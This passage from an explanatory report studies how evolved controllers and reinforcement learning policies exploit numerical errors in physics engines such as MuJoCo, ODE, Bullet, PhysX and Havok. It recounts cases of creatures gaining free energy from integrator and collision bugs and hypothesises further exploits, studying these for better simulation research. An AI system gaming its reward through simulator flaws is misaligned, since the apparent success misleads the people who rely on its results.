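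For ODE, the closest evidence is Boeing's experiment, in which only one of eight walking controllers, each evolved in a single engine, walked on the real robot. The failures are equally consistent with exploitation and overfitting. There is even less evidence for Havok. Neither Lei and colleagues nor Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained policies in it, so their studies could not show whether policies exploit its errors.

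### Simulators outside the five

The most convincing cases are older and come from evolved creatures. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims tried to evolve swimmers in a simulator with a simple Euler integrator, which worked well for typical motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the integration errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

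If the integrator was explicit Euler, the mass-on-a-spring formula explains why speed mattered so much. At h = 10 ms, a part that swings at 2 rad/s gains only 4% in energy over a second, but at 20 rad/s its energy grows about 50-fold. Small, light parts can oscillate fastest, so a controller can exploit the error most by swinging them.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a second error. The collision code threw a creature into the air when the corners of two of its body parts touched in a certain way. After Sims patched both errors, the creatures evolved other ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics.

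Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a larger timestep for robots with fewer cells. Evolution then produced robots of only a few cells. At the large timestep, the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected it, and the force that pushed them back out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

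The energy gained in such a cycle depends strongly on the timestep h. Suppose the ground acts as a spring of stiffness k. A body that pushes into the ground does work against the spring, but one that jumps to a depth d between two collision checks gains the spring's energy, ½kd², without doing that work. At speed v, d can be as large as vh. For a 1 kg body moving at 1 m/s, with k = 10,000 N/m and h = 5 ms, the gain is up to 0.125 joules, a quarter of the body's kinetic energy. At h = 1 ms it is at most 0.005 joules, or 1%.

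The researchers stopped the behaviour by adding damping at the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot and changing how the simulator chose its timestep. The combined effect of these changes is good evidence that the drifting depended on the error, but it doesn't show how much reward each change removed. The extra damping would also have slowed robots that weren't exploiting the error. Lehman and colleagues don't name the simulators behind these two cases, so neither case is evidence about any of the five engines. They name the game engine Torque in another anecdote, in which evolved game characters learned to wiggle up vertical walls until the developers fixed the bug.

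Cheney's robots could exploit the timestep rule only because evolution could change their bodies, which let them shed cells. Buckingham and Bongard make the related point in *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* that an exploit found in a crude simulator can work for one body and be useless for another. How easily a controller can exploit an engine therefore depends partly on what the search can change, and the risk for a robot with a fixed design is probably lower than experiments with evolved bodies suggest.

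### Can case counts, accuracy or transfer replace the test?

MuJoCo would look the most exploitable of the five engines if we counted cases, mainly because people have looked for them there. Lambert and colleagues say researchers test most reinforcement learning algorithms in MuJoCo. They say it became popular because it was available when the field began to grow rapidly, and warn that relying heavily on one benchmark left progress open to gaming.

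A count of reported exploits proves little about an engine that few projects have used. In a hypothetical example, researchers trained controllers in MuJoCo in 1,000 projects and reported five exploits, a rate of 0.5%, but used Havok in only five projects and reported none. If Havok were exactly as exploitable as MuJoCo, five projects would still produce no reports 97.5% of the time. Researchers would need about 600 Havok projects without a report to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

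Published reports of exploits aren't a random sample. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists and picked 32 stories from 90 submissions, with entertainment as one of their aims. They note that researchers usually treat such behaviour as a nuisance, fix the bug and don't publish it. An engine's warnings may also affect which exploits get noticed. MuJoCo printed one when the cheetah's simulation became unstable, but an engine that stays stable by damping fast motion might produce wrong results without any message.

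The amount of training also differs greatly. The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of episodes to discover box surfing, while the search in Bullet that also used the real robot ran at most 8,000 simulated evaluations (40 gaits over 200 generations). A longer search has more chances to find a rare error in any engine.

Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to exploitability. A benchmark usually reports an engine's average error on ordinary motion, while a policy search looks for the errors that most increase reward. Suppose engine A is always wrong by about 1 cm, in a way that no policy can influence. Engine B is wrong by 0.1 cm, except in one situation in a thousand, where it is wrong by 10 cm. B's average error is 0.11 cm, about nine times smaller than A's. But if a policy can reliably bring about the rare situation, B is far more exploitable. Sims's integrator worked well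 for typical motion, and the 2015 comparison, which used only spheres, capsules and a floor, could not have found PhysX's false contacts between thin convex pieces.

Whether an error adds or removes energy matters as well as its size. Implicit Euler removes energy, which can't help a simulated creature jump, so a much smaller error that adds energy is easier to exploit.

A third possible measure, poor transfer, is unreliable because a policy can fail in a new engine for many reasons unrelated to exploits. In *PolySim*, policies trained in Isaac Sim failed in most runs in Isaac Gym, although both simulators run on PhysX. If the policies had relied mainly on errors in PhysX, they should have kept much of their success. The two simulators use different versions and settings, so some errors may differ between them, but most of the loss in success probably has other causes.

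A controller that transfers well between two engines may still exploit an error they share. According to Buckingham and Bongard, Celis and Bongard evolved four-legged robots that had to succeed in two simulators with different approximations of physics but, unlike Boeing, did not test the results in reality.

### What each design might offer a search algorithm

The engines' designs suggest where exploits are likely to be, although the following ideas are hypotheses and the calculations only show their rough size.

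In MuJoCo, the obvious candidate is creep in soft friction. Take the 1 kg box that a sideways push of 3 N should not move. If the formula for soft contact also governs sliding, but without the spring, the box creeps at a speed of

v = (1 − s) a₀ / (s b)

where a₀ is the acceleration that the push would cause without friction, 3 m/s². With s = 0.9 and b = 100 per second, roughly MuJoCo's default, v is 3.3 mm/s. In ten seconds the box moves about 3 cm. A robot that is too weak to move a heavy object could therefore still earn a reward for moving it a few centimetres, just by leaning on it.

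Creep should help much less with walking. In steady walking on flat ground, the forward and backward friction forces cancel over each cycle. In this simple model creep is proportional to force, so it cancels too. A creature could gain from creep only if it varied how strongly its feet resist sliding over the cycle, for example by lifting some of them.

In ODE and in Bullet's Cartesian mode, the joints are a more likely target. A fast-turning limb opens a gap at its joint in each timestep, and the engine closes part of it by adding a velocity of ERP × gap / h. For the rod that turned at 10 rad/s and opened a 5 mm gap in 10 ms, an ERP of 0.2 gives 0.1 m/s. At 20 rad/s the gap and the velocity are four times larger, so the energy involved is 16 times larger. The correction may add or remove energy from the limb, depending on its direction. A search could look for movements in which it usually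 adds energy, such as whipping a light limb. Bullet's joint-coordinate mode should remove this opportunity for ordinary hinges.

PhysX's joint-coordinate articulations also prevent joints from drifting apart, so a controller is more likely to find exploitable errors in contact. PhysX can remove an overlap in a single timestep, so a jumping robot that learns to wedge its foot into a corner could gain a lot of speed unless the user has limited the separation speed. Older versions of PhysX, or any version with the gyroscopic term switched off, would also let a somersaulting creature change its angular momentum in mid-air.

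Havok also ignored the gyroscopic term in 2015, so the same trick might work there. Any other weakness is a guess, based on the view that game developers favour stability over accuracy. Damping that keeps a simulation stable can also hide an energy gain. For example, an integrator might add energy at a rate of about hω², with h = 10 ms, while damping removes it at a rate of 1 per second. In a benchmark at 5 rad/s, the energy would fall by about half in a second, so the gain would go unnoticed. At 20 rad/s, the energy would grow almost 20-fold in a second, and a policy that learned to move that fast could exploit the error. It isn't known whether Havok has this weakness.

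If these guesses are right, PhysX would be the easiest engine to exploit for a robot rewarded for jumping, and MuJoCo for a robot rewarded for pushing objects that should stay put. The most exploitable engine may depend on the task.

### A head-to-head study

None of the studies described so far trains the same controllers in all five engines and then measures how much of their reward depends on the engine's errors. Such a study could start from the method Erez and colleagues used in 2015, copying one model of each robot into every engine. The tasks should reward different things, such as running speed, jump height, turning in mid-air and pushing a heavy box. The motors, observations and control rate should be the same in every engine. Each engine needs two sets of runs, one with default settings and one with contact settings fitted to the same real recordings, because the defaults alone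 can determine the result.

The researchers would then train policies with the same algorithm and number of simulated steps. They would run each finished policy in a corrected version of the engine, retrain it there and compute the two bracketed terms in the equation above. The corrected engine could have a much smaller timestep, a stricter solver and options, such as a cone-shaped friction limit, that remove known model errors. The energy and momentum checks would help identify the error behind each drop in reward.

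The number of runs matters, because the cheetah's cartwheel appeared with some search methods and not with others. If exploits appeared in 30% of runs in one engine and 10% in another, researchers would need about 60 runs per engine on each task to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Five engines and four tasks would require 1,200 training runs, not counting any retraining, and the second set of contact settings would require another 1,200. Repeating part of the study with ten times as much training would show whether an engine that seems safe merely takes longer to exploit.

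Havok would be the hardest engine to include, because researchers would first have to build the working joint controller that the 2015 comparison lacked.
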